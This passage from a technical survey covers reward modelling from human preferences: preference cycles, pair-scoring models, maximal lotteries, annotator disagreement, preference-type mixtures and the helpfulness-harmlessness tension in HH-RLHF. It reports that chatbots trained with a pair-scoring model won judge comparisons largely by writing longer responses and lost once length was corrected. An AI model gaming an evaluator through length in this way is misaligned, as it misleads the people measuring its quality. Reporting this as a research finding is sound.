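The preferences of the person who judged by rigour, richness and vividness formed a cycle because they counted criteria and ignored the size of each advantage. If the criteria come with numbers, a developer can weight and add them. For example, if an answer gets 3 points for first place on a criterion, 2 for second and 1 for third, and the weights are 0.5 for rigour, 0.3 for richness and 0.2 for vividness, then A scores 2.2, B scores 2.1 and C scores 1.7. No choice of weights can produce a cycle, because each answer gets a single score, but the weights decide which answer wins.

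Comparing options by majority across unweighted measures produces cycles in practice. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared pairs of language models this way, using measures such as accuracy, running time and output length on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. It found a cycle in 51 of the subjects, but a subject counted if any three of the six measures produced a cycle among any three models, so the figure doesn't mean that most triples are cyclic.

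A weighted sum can't express every goal. Suppose one answer scores 10 for rigour and 0 for vividness, another scores 0 for rigour and 10 for vividness, and a third scores 4 for both. A developer who wants the weaker quality to be as good as possible should choose the third answer. But if the weights add up to 1, the larger weight is at least 0.5, so one of the lopsided answers gets at least 5 while the balanced one gets 4. A single score could still express this goal for individual answers, by using the lower of each answer's two scores.

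Policies are harder because they can mix answers. A policy that flips a coin between the two lopsided answers averages 5 on each quality, so it beats the balanced answer if the goal is to raise the lower average. No reward on individual answers makes this policy strictly best, because its expected reward is the average of the two answers' rewards, which is never more than the larger of them.

Halpern and colleagues give a similar example with people. One response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's rewards together, favours the first response. Shirali and colleagues objected to such goals because comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to a constant. This objection is weaker when the developer has measured the objectives on comparable scales.

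Some people would rather not trade one objective against another. In Bianconi's master's thesis, *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, a person comparing two paths of an agent can call one better, worse or equally good, or call the two incomparable. The learner estimates several rewards at once. If all of them favour one path, the person should probably call it better. If the paths score about the same on every reward, they are equal, and if some rewards strongly favour one path while others strongly favour the other, they are incomparable.

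One of the thesis's models gives each of the four answers a strength and turns the strengths into probabilities, so that a stronger answer is exponentially more likely. With two rewards and differences d₁ and d₂, the strengths are

- better: (d₁ + d₂)/√2
- worse: −(d₁ + d₂)/√2
- incomparable: |d₁ − d₂|/√2
- equally good: a constant K, learned from the data.

If K is 1, differences of 3 and 3 give "better" a probability of 95%, and differences of 3 and −3 give "incomparable" a probability of 94%. In the example about Rome, the cycle appears only because the person has to choose between the options in each pair. If "incomparable" were an allowed answer, they could give it for all three pairs.

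This extra answer makes training harder. The probability of "incomparable" should be near 1 when the rewards conflict strongly in either direction and near 0 when they don't differ. The loss for that answer therefore has a hump in the middle, and Bianconi proves that no model with these properties can have a convex loss, which would have no false minimum where training might get stuck. The problem may be mild, because in a test with 44,850 pairs of paths on a small grid, ten runs of each model reached nearly the same loss. But the thesis's own models generated the labels, and nobody has shown that people use "incomparable" in this way.

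### Scoring pairs instead of responses

If one score per response is too restrictive, a model can score pairs of responses instead. The simplest design takes both responses as input and predicts which one people will choose. It can represent any cycle, but comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 model runs, and the prediction can change with the order of the two responses.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each response a list of numbers. In the smallest version, each response has two, say (a, b) for one and (c, d) for the other, and the logarithm of the first response's odds of winning is

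ad − bc.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so their order doesn't affect the predicted preference. If the second number is always 1, the formula becomes a − c, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If the pairs for A, B and C are instead points spaced equally around a circle of radius 0.89, each response beats the next 67% of the time, as in the example with three groups. Longer lists of numbers can represent any pattern of choices, and the model still processes each response only once.

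The researchers tested this on four sets of comparisons that they built to contain cycles, such as honesty over truthfulness, truthfulness over helpfulness, and helpfulness over honesty. Their model predicted 100% of the choices correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50 and 63%. A ranking can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so a single score could reach at most about 67%. On the ordinary comparisons in RewardBench, accuracy rose from 74.9 to 82.3% with a small base model and from 90.6 to 91.9% with a larger one. That improvement isn't necessarily evidence of cycles, since a more flexible model may fit better anyway.

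The benefits for a finished chatbot are doubtful. Zhang and colleagues trained chatbots with either a pair-scoring model or a Bradley-Terry model, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. After three rounds, the pair-scoring model gave the higher win rate in all four set-ups. It also led to longer responses, and when the benchmark corrected for length, it did worse in all four. In one case the average response grew to 3,249 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 1,969 for the Bradley-Terry version. Later work such as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on this design and separates the part of the preferences that forms an order from the part that forms cycles.

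### Choosing a lottery over responses

A model of pairwise preferences doesn't determine which answer to give when each one loses to another. One solution is to pick an answer at random, with probabilities chosen so that no alternative beats the pick more than half of the time. Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery. For the three equal groups, it picks each answer a third of the time.

The lottery and the fitted score can disagree when the groups are unequal. Suppose 40% of users rank A-B-C, 20% rank B-C-A and 40% rank C-A-B. Then 80% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The fitted score puts A first because A beats B by so much, so a developer who trains a chatbot hard to maximize the score gets one that nearly always answers A, though most users prefer C to A. The maximal lottery picks C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each. Counting a tie as half a win, it wins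 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 50% of comparisons against a chatbot that always answers A, and also 50% against one that always answers B or always answers C.

Google DeepMind's Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to whole policies. Two policies play a game in which each is rewarded for producing the response people prefer, and training aims for an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing on its own. In practice, the language model trains against versions of itself.

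This method has the lowest possible worst-case distortion. Halpern and colleagues point out that, unlike the Bradley-Terry fit, it keeps its guarantee under a penalty on drift from the starting model, if we compare the policy with the best one that drifts no further.

However, Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a drift penalty, the equilibrium mixes responses exactly when no response beats all the others. In their example, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53% of the votes, so the equilibrium policy always gives the fourth. In the admissions example, where 80% of users prefer to skip the grant, the policy would never mention the grant. The equilibrium resolves cycles, but it contains no more information than the fitted score about how much each group stands to gain.

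Adding an exact duplicate of a response does no harm, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding a slightly different version can change the lottery, however small the difference. The lottery also doesn't give users in the equal-groups example better answers on average. If the chatbot always answers A, one group gets its favourite, one its second choice and one its last. With the lottery, every user has an equal chance of getting their favourite, second choice or last.

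### How common cycles are

Cycles look more common in theory than in the evidence. Liu and colleagues found by simulation that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses give a cycle. That figure comes from treating all divisions as equally likely, not from measuring people's preferences.

They also prove that if at least three labellers rank a growing number of responses, the chance of a cycle somewhere approaches 100%. In the more general version of the theorem, each response has a weight, and a labeller fills the first place with probability proportional to the weights, then the second place from the remaining responses, and so on. An unlimited number of such labellers would choose y over z at a rate of

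weight(y) / (weight(y) + weight(z)),

which is a Bradley-Terry model and contains no cycles. So the cycles in the theorem come from asking only a few people.

Chance also creates cycles when each pair gets a single answer. Suppose a population with one reward function chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 84%. If we ask about each pair once, the answers form a cycle 15% of the time, compared with 25% for coin flips. These chance cycles are equally likely to run in either direction, which is another form of the loop test. In the population with three equal groups, and a new person for each question, the answers form the cycle A-B-C-A 8 times in 27 and the reverse cycle once in 27. By repeating the comparisons, a developer can therefore tell a real cycle from chance.

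Most recent measurements concern AI judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of GPT-4o's judgements of long answers, 12.2% of Llama 4's and 15.3% of Gemini 2.5's. Even the highest rate is about what chance gives in the example with one reward function. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 language models choose which of two questions to answer and found fewer cycles in more capable models (a correlation of −0.67). Some of the cycles arose because models tended to choose the option in a certain position. A model that always picks the first option will form a cycle if it sees A before B, B before C and C before A. When models with a strong tendency of this kind were excluded, the correlation was −0.60, and the trend on a second set of tasks was no longer clear.

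Chawla and colleagues make the best case that some cycles are more than noise. They asked seven language models to compare every pair among 50 items, using four wordings and presenting each pair in both orders, and checked for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Violations were more common than independent noise around a single ranking could explain, even with the wording and presentation order held fixed.

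This doesn't prove that the models contain several orders, because Xing's example of uneven attention also breaks the condition with only one reward function. The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry types, allowing for some random answers. The mixture predicted unseen pairs better than a single type on moral dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes, but made little difference for jokes and city populations. Half-lives aren't a matter of values, so some of the extra orders must be mistakes. In the city task, one model ranked Denver third in two of its orders and 41st in the main one.

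The researchers fitted the same mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should spare. The largest type, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, protected doctors and executives instead, and the remaining 15% resembled neither. The researchers haven't checked these types against other information about the respondents.

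*ELSPR* gives two causes of cycles in AI judges: answers too similar for the judge to tell apart, and criteria that conflict, such as rigour and vividness. Developers tend to treat both kinds of cycle as errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process that corrects or down-weights comparisons when they form cycles that contradict a preference model checked against human-verified labels. Together with other checks, this raised agreement with human judgements on subjective questions from 76%, for human annotation alone, to 84%. But a preference model with one score per response can't represent a cycle, so a filter that relies on such a model will remove real cycles along with the mistakes.

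## An even split between two answers

A developer may not be able to tell from an even split on one pair of responses whether people disagree or are undecided. Suppose 1,000 people each compare the same two responses once, and 500 choose A. Perhaps everyone is unsure and might answer differently tomorrow. Perhaps there are two camps, each of which would give the same answer every time. Or perhaps nobody has a preference, and people picked a response only because the form required one.

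How the developer should handle an even split depends on its cause. If people are unsure, the developer can treat the variation as noise and average it out. If there are two camps, it may be better to give each camp the response it wants. If nobody has a preference, the developer could drop the pair or ask a clearer question.

### What an anonymous forced choice records

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much of this the choices can reveal. They count a person's true response to a pair as +1 if the person prefers A, −1 if the person prefers B, and 0 if there is no preference either way, which covers ties, refusals and responses the person can't compare. Call the average of the responses a person would give on many occasions that person's lean. Three quantities then describe the pair:

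- the average direction, μ, is the mean lean over all people
- firm disagreement, τ, is the variance of the lean from one person to another
- missing preference, α, is the average probability of a 0.

When the form forces a choice, the model assumes that people with no preference toss a fair coin. The share of people who choose A is then (1 + μ)/2, which depends on neither τ nor α. Unlimited anonymous choices therefore determine the average direction and nothing else. All three explanations of the even split have μ = 0:

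| | Firm disagreement (τ) | Missing preference (α) | Two people give different answers | One person, asked twice, gives different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Two firm camps | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Uneven splits are ambiguous too. The theorem says that the data fit any combination of τ and α that satisfies

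α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

If 70% of people choose A, μ is 0.4. Perhaps 70% firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, which makes τ 0.84 and α zero. Or 40% may firmly prefer A while nobody prefers B and the other 60% choose at random with equal odds. Only a unanimous result removes the ambiguity. A better statistical test can't remove it, because for any two populations with the same μ, a test that uses only these choices will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

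### Asking twice and letting people abstain

The last column of the table points to one remedy, which is to ask some people the same question again. Write each forced choice as +1 or −1. Two answers differ with probability (1 − the average of their product)/2. For two different people, the average product is μ². For one person asked twice, it is the average squared lean, which equals μ² + τ. Subtracting gives

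(rate at which two people differ) − (rate at which one person differs from their earlier answer) = τ/2.

The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Showing a contractor the same pair twice would settle whether they shared one reward function and made mistakes, or had different values and made no mistakes. In the first case, a contractor would give a different answer the second time about 27% of the time, as often as a colleague would disagree. In the second case, the contractor's answer would never change.

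Asking people the same question again can't separate those who are unsure from those with no preference, since both change their answers half of the time. To find out how many people have no preference, the developer has to let them abstain. But abstentions alone can't separate people who are unsure from those in the two camps. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both repeated questions and abstentions to determine all three quantities.

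The remedies depend on assumptions about people. The second answer has to be a fresh one, because someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will seem to have a firmer preference than they do. Offering the option to abstain must not change how people who don't abstain answer. It also matters that people with no preference choose as if by a fair coin, because if they tend to pick whichever response comes first on the screen, forced choices don't even reveal the average direction of preference. The researchers chose the fair coin because it is the most favourable case for forced choices.

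So far, only synthetic data support the method. In one test, the forced choices looked alike across questions, and a program had to decide for each question whether to average out the disagreement, personalise or ask again. With 512 anonymous choices per question it did little better than guessing, and it became reliable only when it also had repeats and abstentions. Saravanan and colleagues generated the data from the constructions in their proofs, so the test checks their algebra without testing their assumptions.

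The amount of data needed could also be a problem. To guarantee the right decision 95% of the time on a single question from that test, the paper's formula requires about 36,000 anonymous choices, 9,000 repeated pairs of choices and 570 choices with the option to abstain. The formula is very conservative, and the program worked with at most 64 repeats. But most preference datasets contain one choice per question. A developer could estimate the average τ over many questions with much less data, though this wouldn't show which questions divide people.

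In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who repeated their comparisons after three days chose the same response 68% of the time overall, and 18% of judgements in the main dataset were ties. Neither figure gives τ, because each participant judged answers to their own questions and nobody else judged the same pairs.

### The same splits from different rankings

Now suppose there are three responses, and repeats and abstentions have shown that people have a firm preference on every pair. The developer still doesn't know how one person's preferences fit together. Here are two populations:

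| | Half of the people | The other half | Favourite of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population | A-B-C | C-B-A | A 50%, C 50% |
| Second population | B-A-C | C-A-B | B 50%, C 50% |

In both populations, every pair splits 50-50 and has μ = 0, τ = 1 and α = 0. A preference model would give all three responses the same score in either case. But if we ask people to pick a favourite from all three, nobody in the first population picks B and nobody in the second picks A.

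The difference matters to a developer who can offer users two responses to choose from. Offering A and C gives everyone in the first population their favourite, but half of the second population gets only their second choice. The difference also matters for predicting what a user wants. Someone who chooses A over B also prefers B to C in the first population, but C to B in the second.

### Rewards that rise and fall together

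In the first population, the people who value A most value C least. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of pattern by treating each person's rewards as a draw from a multivariate normal distribution. Each response has an average reward, and the rewards for any two responses may be correlated. If the correlation is positive, people who like one response more than average tend to like the other more than average too. The standard model has no such correlations, so a user's past choices don't change its predictions about that user.

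They prove that comparisons of pairs never determine the correlations if there are three or more responses. We can see why by counting unknowns. Adding the same amount to all of a person's rewards, or changing the unit, doesn't affect any choice. With three responses, this leaves four unknowns (two differences in average reward, plus three numbers for how the rewards vary together, minus one for the unit), but the three pairs supply only three percentages. With n responses, there are n − 2 more unknowns than pairs. For example, if all the average rewards are equal, every pair splits 50-50 whatever the correlations are.

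Asking people for their favourite of three supplies the missing information. Anyone who prefers B to C either puts B first or ranks the responses A-B-C. Therefore

share who rank A-B-C = (share who choose B over C) − (share who pick B from all three).

This gives 50% − 0% = 50% in the first population and 50% − 50% = 0% in the second. The same subtraction works for every other ranking. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these shares determine the averages and the correlations, apart from the zero point and the unit.

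The result depends on the rewards being normally distributed. Estimating the correlations also requires that no ranking of any three responses is too rare. The paper gives a method whose data requirement grows roughly with the square of the number of responses, and proves that no method can do much better as that number grows. But the requirement also grows with the 24th power of the rarity of the rarest ranking, so if that ranking becomes half as common, the guarantee requires about 17 million times as much data. The theorem shows that the correlations can be learned in principle, but it would be a poor guide to how much data to collect.

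The researchers tested the idea by showing a model how a person ranked four items and asking which of two others the person would prefer. On artificial data with equal average rewards and strong correlations, a model trained on favourites of three was right 79% of the time, while the same kind of model trained on pairs was right 50% of the time. On real data about sushi, jokes and films, the advantage was smaller:

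| | Standard model, pairs | Correlated model, pairs | Correlated model, favourites of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi (every person ranked every item) | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix films (the most-rated ones) | 61% | 56% | 61% |

Training on favourites chosen from three items improved the correlated model's accuracy by one to five percentage points across the datasets. Its accuracy then ranged from one point below the standard model's to two points above. Some items are more popular than others, and a model that captures only these differences already gets most of the available accuracy.

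The learned correlations look sensible. People who liked *Spider-Man* tended to like its sequel (0.56), and people who liked *Memento* tended not to like *Pearl Harbor* (−0.41). The correlations also changed which two kinds of sushi were chosen as the menu that would please people most. The standard model picked two kinds of tuna, while the correlated model replaced one with sea urchin, which divides people and appeals to those who care less for tuna. More people in the test group then found their favourite on the menu.

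### Two types with opposite values

A population may also consist of a few distinct types. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) assume that a response's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that the weights differ between users. They ask whether one can infer from users' choices how the weights are distributed in the population.

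With one comparison per user, the answer is no, even if the number of users is unlimited. Suppose half of the users have certain weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. If the first half prefer A to B by a gap of d, the second half prefer B to A by the same gap, and A's share of the choices is

½σ(d) + ½σ(−d) = ½.

This holds for every pair of responses and any weights, so the data look the same whether users feel strongly or don't care.

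A choice from three responses does show how strongly they feel. Say there is a long, a medium and a short response. One half of the users prefer longer responses and the other half prefer shorter ones, with the medium response exactly in between. If the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to larger sets, the choices are:

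| Gap in reward between neighbouring lengths | Any pair | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50-50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 50-50 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| 2 | 50-50 | 44% | 12% | 44% |

Fewer people pick the compromise when preferences are stronger. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem that Fox and others proved for economics in 2012. Under this theorem, one choice per user from three or more options determines the whole distribution of users' weights, given enough users. The theorem requires that the distribution not have very heavy tails, that the features of the responses vary continuously around zero, and that a user's weights be independent of the responses that user sees.

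The last condition is plausible when a developer assigns prompts to paid annotators at random, but much less so when users write their own. For example, low-income students probably ask a college admissions assistant about financial aid more often than other students, so their weights and prompts would be related. The theorem also requires the noise to follow the assumed formula exactly.

An alternative is to ask each user many questions. If the comparisons are varied enough, a user's choice rates determine their weights directly. But this requires at least as many different comparisons as there are features, and a realistic preference model may use thousands of features.

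The same paper proposes an algorithm for finding types, called EM-DPO. It starts with several copies of a language model, one for each supposed type, and alternates between two steps:

1. For each annotator, calculate the probability of belonging to each type, from how well each copy predicts that annotator's choices.
2. Retrain each copy on everyone's choices, weighting each annotator by the probability of belonging to that copy's type.

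For example, suppose there are two equally common types and an annotator has made three choices. If the first copy gave each choice a probability of 0.8 and the second gave each 0.4, the annotator belongs to the first type with probability 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.4³), or 89%. After a single choice, the probability would be 67%.

The researchers tested this on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice, from either two or three phrases. For the opposite personalities, accuracy was 52% and 55% with choices from two phrases, and 58% for both with choices from three. The theory predicts this improvement, but models trained with the true labels reached 76% and 77%. For the third personality, accuracy was slightly lower with choices from three phrases (63%) than with choices from two (65%).

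A second test simulated users from opinion polls in four countries, with 32 questions per user and two options per question. EM-DPO's accuracy ranged from 71% to 77%, while a single model trained on everyone's choices scored between 68% and 75%. EM-DPO did better than the single model for two countries and worse for the other two. The scoring also favoured EM-DPO a little, because each country's result came from whichever EM-DPO copy suited it best.

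### How many types the data can separate

The phrase "the necessity of ternary preferences" in the paper's subtitle goes further than the proof, which shows that pairwise preferences fail for some populations. One such population is two equal groups with opposite values, but most populations aren't split so evenly.

*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that anonymous pairwise comparisons are usually enough to identify two Bradley-Terry types, provided people compare at least five items. Counting unknowns and pairs again makes this plausible. Five items give ten pairs and nine unknowns, which are four independent reward differences for each type and the first type's share. Four items give only six pairs for seven unknowns.

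"Usually" here means that if we drew the rewards and the shares at random, the chance of getting an exception would be zero. The population with opposite values is one of the exceptions. The theorem assumes that there are exactly two types and that each follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and it doesn't cover how much data is needed. Near an exception, two very different populations can have almost equal choice rates, so a developer with a finite dataset may be no better off than the pessimistic theorem suggests.

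Studies of complete rankings usually assume the Plackett-Luce model, in which people fill the places one at a time according to the items' weights, as in the earlier theorem about cycles. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) prove in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* that rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer items can't always identify k types, so two types need at least four items.

This result casts doubt on an earlier analysis of an Irish election, which found four voting blocs among people who had ranked five candidates. Zhao and colleagues point out that a different set of blocs might fit the same votes equally well. The limits are much looser if we accept rare exceptions. Their theorem then allows up to 24 types with ten items but only two with six, and it doesn't cover five.

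People often can't rank everything, so Zhao and Xia consider partial information in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019). They prove that choices from sets of two, three and four items together identify any two types. Choices from sets of two and three alone don't always identify them. Chidambaram and colleagues can identify the types from sets of three because their model assumes that the same few weights determine the rewards of all responses, which leaves less to learn.

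All these results get some of their information from the assumed noise. Without such an assumption, larger sets may not help at all. Consider two populations that rank four responses:

| | Half of the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First population | A-B-C-D | B-A-D-C |
| Second population | A-B-D-C | B-A-C-D |

Whichever responses we offer, both populations choose in the same proportions. If the set contains both A and B, each gets half of the choices. If it contains only one of them, that one gets all the choices, and if it contains neither, C and D split the choices evenly. But in the first population, people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, while in the second they prefer D to C. As *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) explains, economists have known since the 1990s that different distributions of preferences can produce identical choice frequencies.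 When people choose between lotteries and judge them by expected reward, however, the frequencies determine the distribution uniquely. For ordinary choices, asking one person about both pairs would show which population they came from.

### What lies behind annotators' disagreement

The theorems can't establish which explanation is most common in practice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose different responses and at least one felt more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged.

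The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes. A pair could have several:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| How technical the response is | 10% | 10% |
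| Whether to refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Whether the model is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |

The researchers conclude that individual tastes and readings influence more than 75% of the disagreements, and that simple annotation errors are a minority. This fits the idea of firm camps, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers assigned the causes themselves, and each judgement of a pair came from a different annotator, so the data don't show whether anyone would give the same answer again. If one response is long and the other short, the researchers would see the same cause whether annotators firmly prefer different lengths or each wavers between wanting detail and wanting brevity.

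Preference models score divided pairs much as they score agreed ones. One model, trained to predict average helpfulness ratings, scored the two responses 1.57 apart on average when annotators agreed which was better, and 1.34 apart when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Training on every annotator's judgement instead of the majority's did not solve the problem. In theory, a pair that splits evenly should get a gap of zero, but a real model has to predict from the text whether people would agree about it. Zhang and colleagues were better able to identify divided pairs with models that predict a spread of scores for each response.

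High disagreement is common elsewhere too. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. On a yes-or-no version of the task, an AI judge scored 0.76 on turns where no human label had a majority and 0.93 on turns where all five people agreed.

Repeated ratings suggest that at least some disagreement comes from people who have no settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where one annotator rated very similar items more than once on a 100-point scale. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, and in 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of possibly harmful prompts. One PluriHarms annotator rated two requests for help disabling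 a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and scored one 100 for harm and the other 0.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and response were exactly the same both times. The researchers sorted these cases by what seemed to be behind the change:

- 25 were non-attitudes, where there was little to have a preference about. One annotator rated the reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot. One annotator gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
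- 4 were failures of measurement, such as careless reading.
- 1 was a real but unsettled opinion.

The first two groups roughly match the missing preferences and the unsure people in the even split. The proportions don't describe annotators in general, because the 44 cases include only ratings that had changed by at least 15 points, so firm opinions could hardly appear among them. The researchers also assigned each cause themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did.

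Inconsistent annotators can affect the combined result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent ones. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased in one direction and doesn't average out. Part of the 13-point gap may have a simpler explanation, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. No one has yet tested whether removing these annotators would improve a preference model.

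They also describe a kind of disagreement that would be misclassified by asking each annotator the same question repeatedly. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will give the same answer every time, so the formula for τ will count them as having firm, opposing preferences. The annotators might still agree about which response is more informative and which is more supportive, and clearer instructions could remove the disagreement without anyone changing their mind.

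## Helpful and harmless ratings pooled in one dataset

Most preference datasets don't record which reward function each rating reflects, so it is hard to measure how the missing label affects the fitted score. HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, is an exception. Raters judged helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in the other, and the two parts come in separate files. Researchers can train on each part separately, then on both pooled without the label, and compare the results.

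*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company collected the data. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two responses at every turn. In one task they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so a developer has to reverse those choices before training. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and agreed with their choices only about 63% of the time.

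The two objectives conflict so sharply that a preference model trained on only one part of the data did much worse than chance on the other. Models trained on a mixture did well on both, and Bai and colleagues suggest that such a model may first classify the conversation and then score the responses by the objective that fits it. Larger models handled the mixture better. Multiplying the weight of the harmlessness comparisons by ten reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

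### Removing the label

Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF to study hidden context, which here is the objective behind each comparison. The helpfulness part consists mostly of ordinary requests and the harmlessness part of provocations, so at first their pooled models could infer the objective from the prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite objective, so that the prompt no longer indicated which one applied.

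They then trained preference models from Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model from Meta, on the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness comparisons, or both. One test used 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts written to trick chatbots into meeting harmful requests. It counted how often each model scored the harmful response higher. The other test measured how often each model agreed with people about which response was more helpful.

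| Trained on | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without the label | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A response that does what the user asked often looks more helpful than a refusal, even if the request was harmful. The model trained on helpfulness therefore scored the harmful response higher about half of the time. The model trained on harmlessness almost never did, but its accuracy at picking the more helpful response was no better than chance. The model trained on the pooled data kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but still scored the harmful response higher in 47 of the 187 pairs. The pooled scores follow the Borda count, so a harmful response that beats most others on helpfulness can get the higher score overall.

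These results come from a small 2023 model and from data that the researchers altered to make the problem harder. GPT-3.5's judgments matched the original human labels only 63% of the time when the objective was the same, so the new labels also added noise. The researchers tested how the models ranked responses but didn't train a chatbot with them, so 25.1% isn't the rate at which a chatbot would give harmful answers.

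With the original labels, pooling can still do damage. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small preference models on HH-RLHF and tested them on newer benchmarks. Their average accuracy on four of the tests was:

| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval, hard) | 96% | 16% | 94% |
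| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.2% | 96% | 42% |
| Refusing unsafe requests (XSTest) | 12% | 99% | 86% |
| Answering safe requests that sound unsafe (XSTest) | 91% | 6% | 64% |

The pooled models handled ordinary instructions almost as well as the helpfulness models, but on dangerous requests they had less than half the harmlessness models' accuracy. Missing information about the objective can't fully explain this, because the prompts in this data reveal it. Tanwar and Atanasova found that the two objectives rely on many of the same neurons. Switching off the shared neurons in the pooled models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 10 percentage points, while switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by at most about one point. Larger models may have less of this problem, as Bai and colleagues found.

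### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning for data that doesn't record which objective each comparison was judged on. The model gives each response a spread of possible scores, meant to represent how its reward varies with this hidden context. A helpful but harmful response should get a wider spread than one everyone values alike. Because the spread is meant to represent this variation rather than a lack of data, it should remain even with unlimited comparisons.

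The mean-and-variance form uses a normal distribution and works as follows:

1. For each response, the model outputs a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ.
2. To predict a choice between A and B, it treats their scores as independent draws from their distributions. The difference between the draws is also normal, with mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance σ(A)² + σ(B)².
3. The predicted chance of choosing A is the chance that this difference is positive.
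4. If the annotator chose A, the loss is the negative logarithm of that chance:

−log Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If every response had the same σ, this would be the ordinary preference model with a slightly different curve in place of the logistic one.

The model infers a response's spread from upsets, so a response that often loses to weak rivals and often beats strong ones should get a wide spread. Suppose a response has a mean of 1, and a weaker rival has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The first response should win 99.8% of the time if its standard deviation is also 0.5, but only 83% of the time if it is 2. Against a stronger rival with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the wider spread should raise its win rate from 0.2% to 17%.

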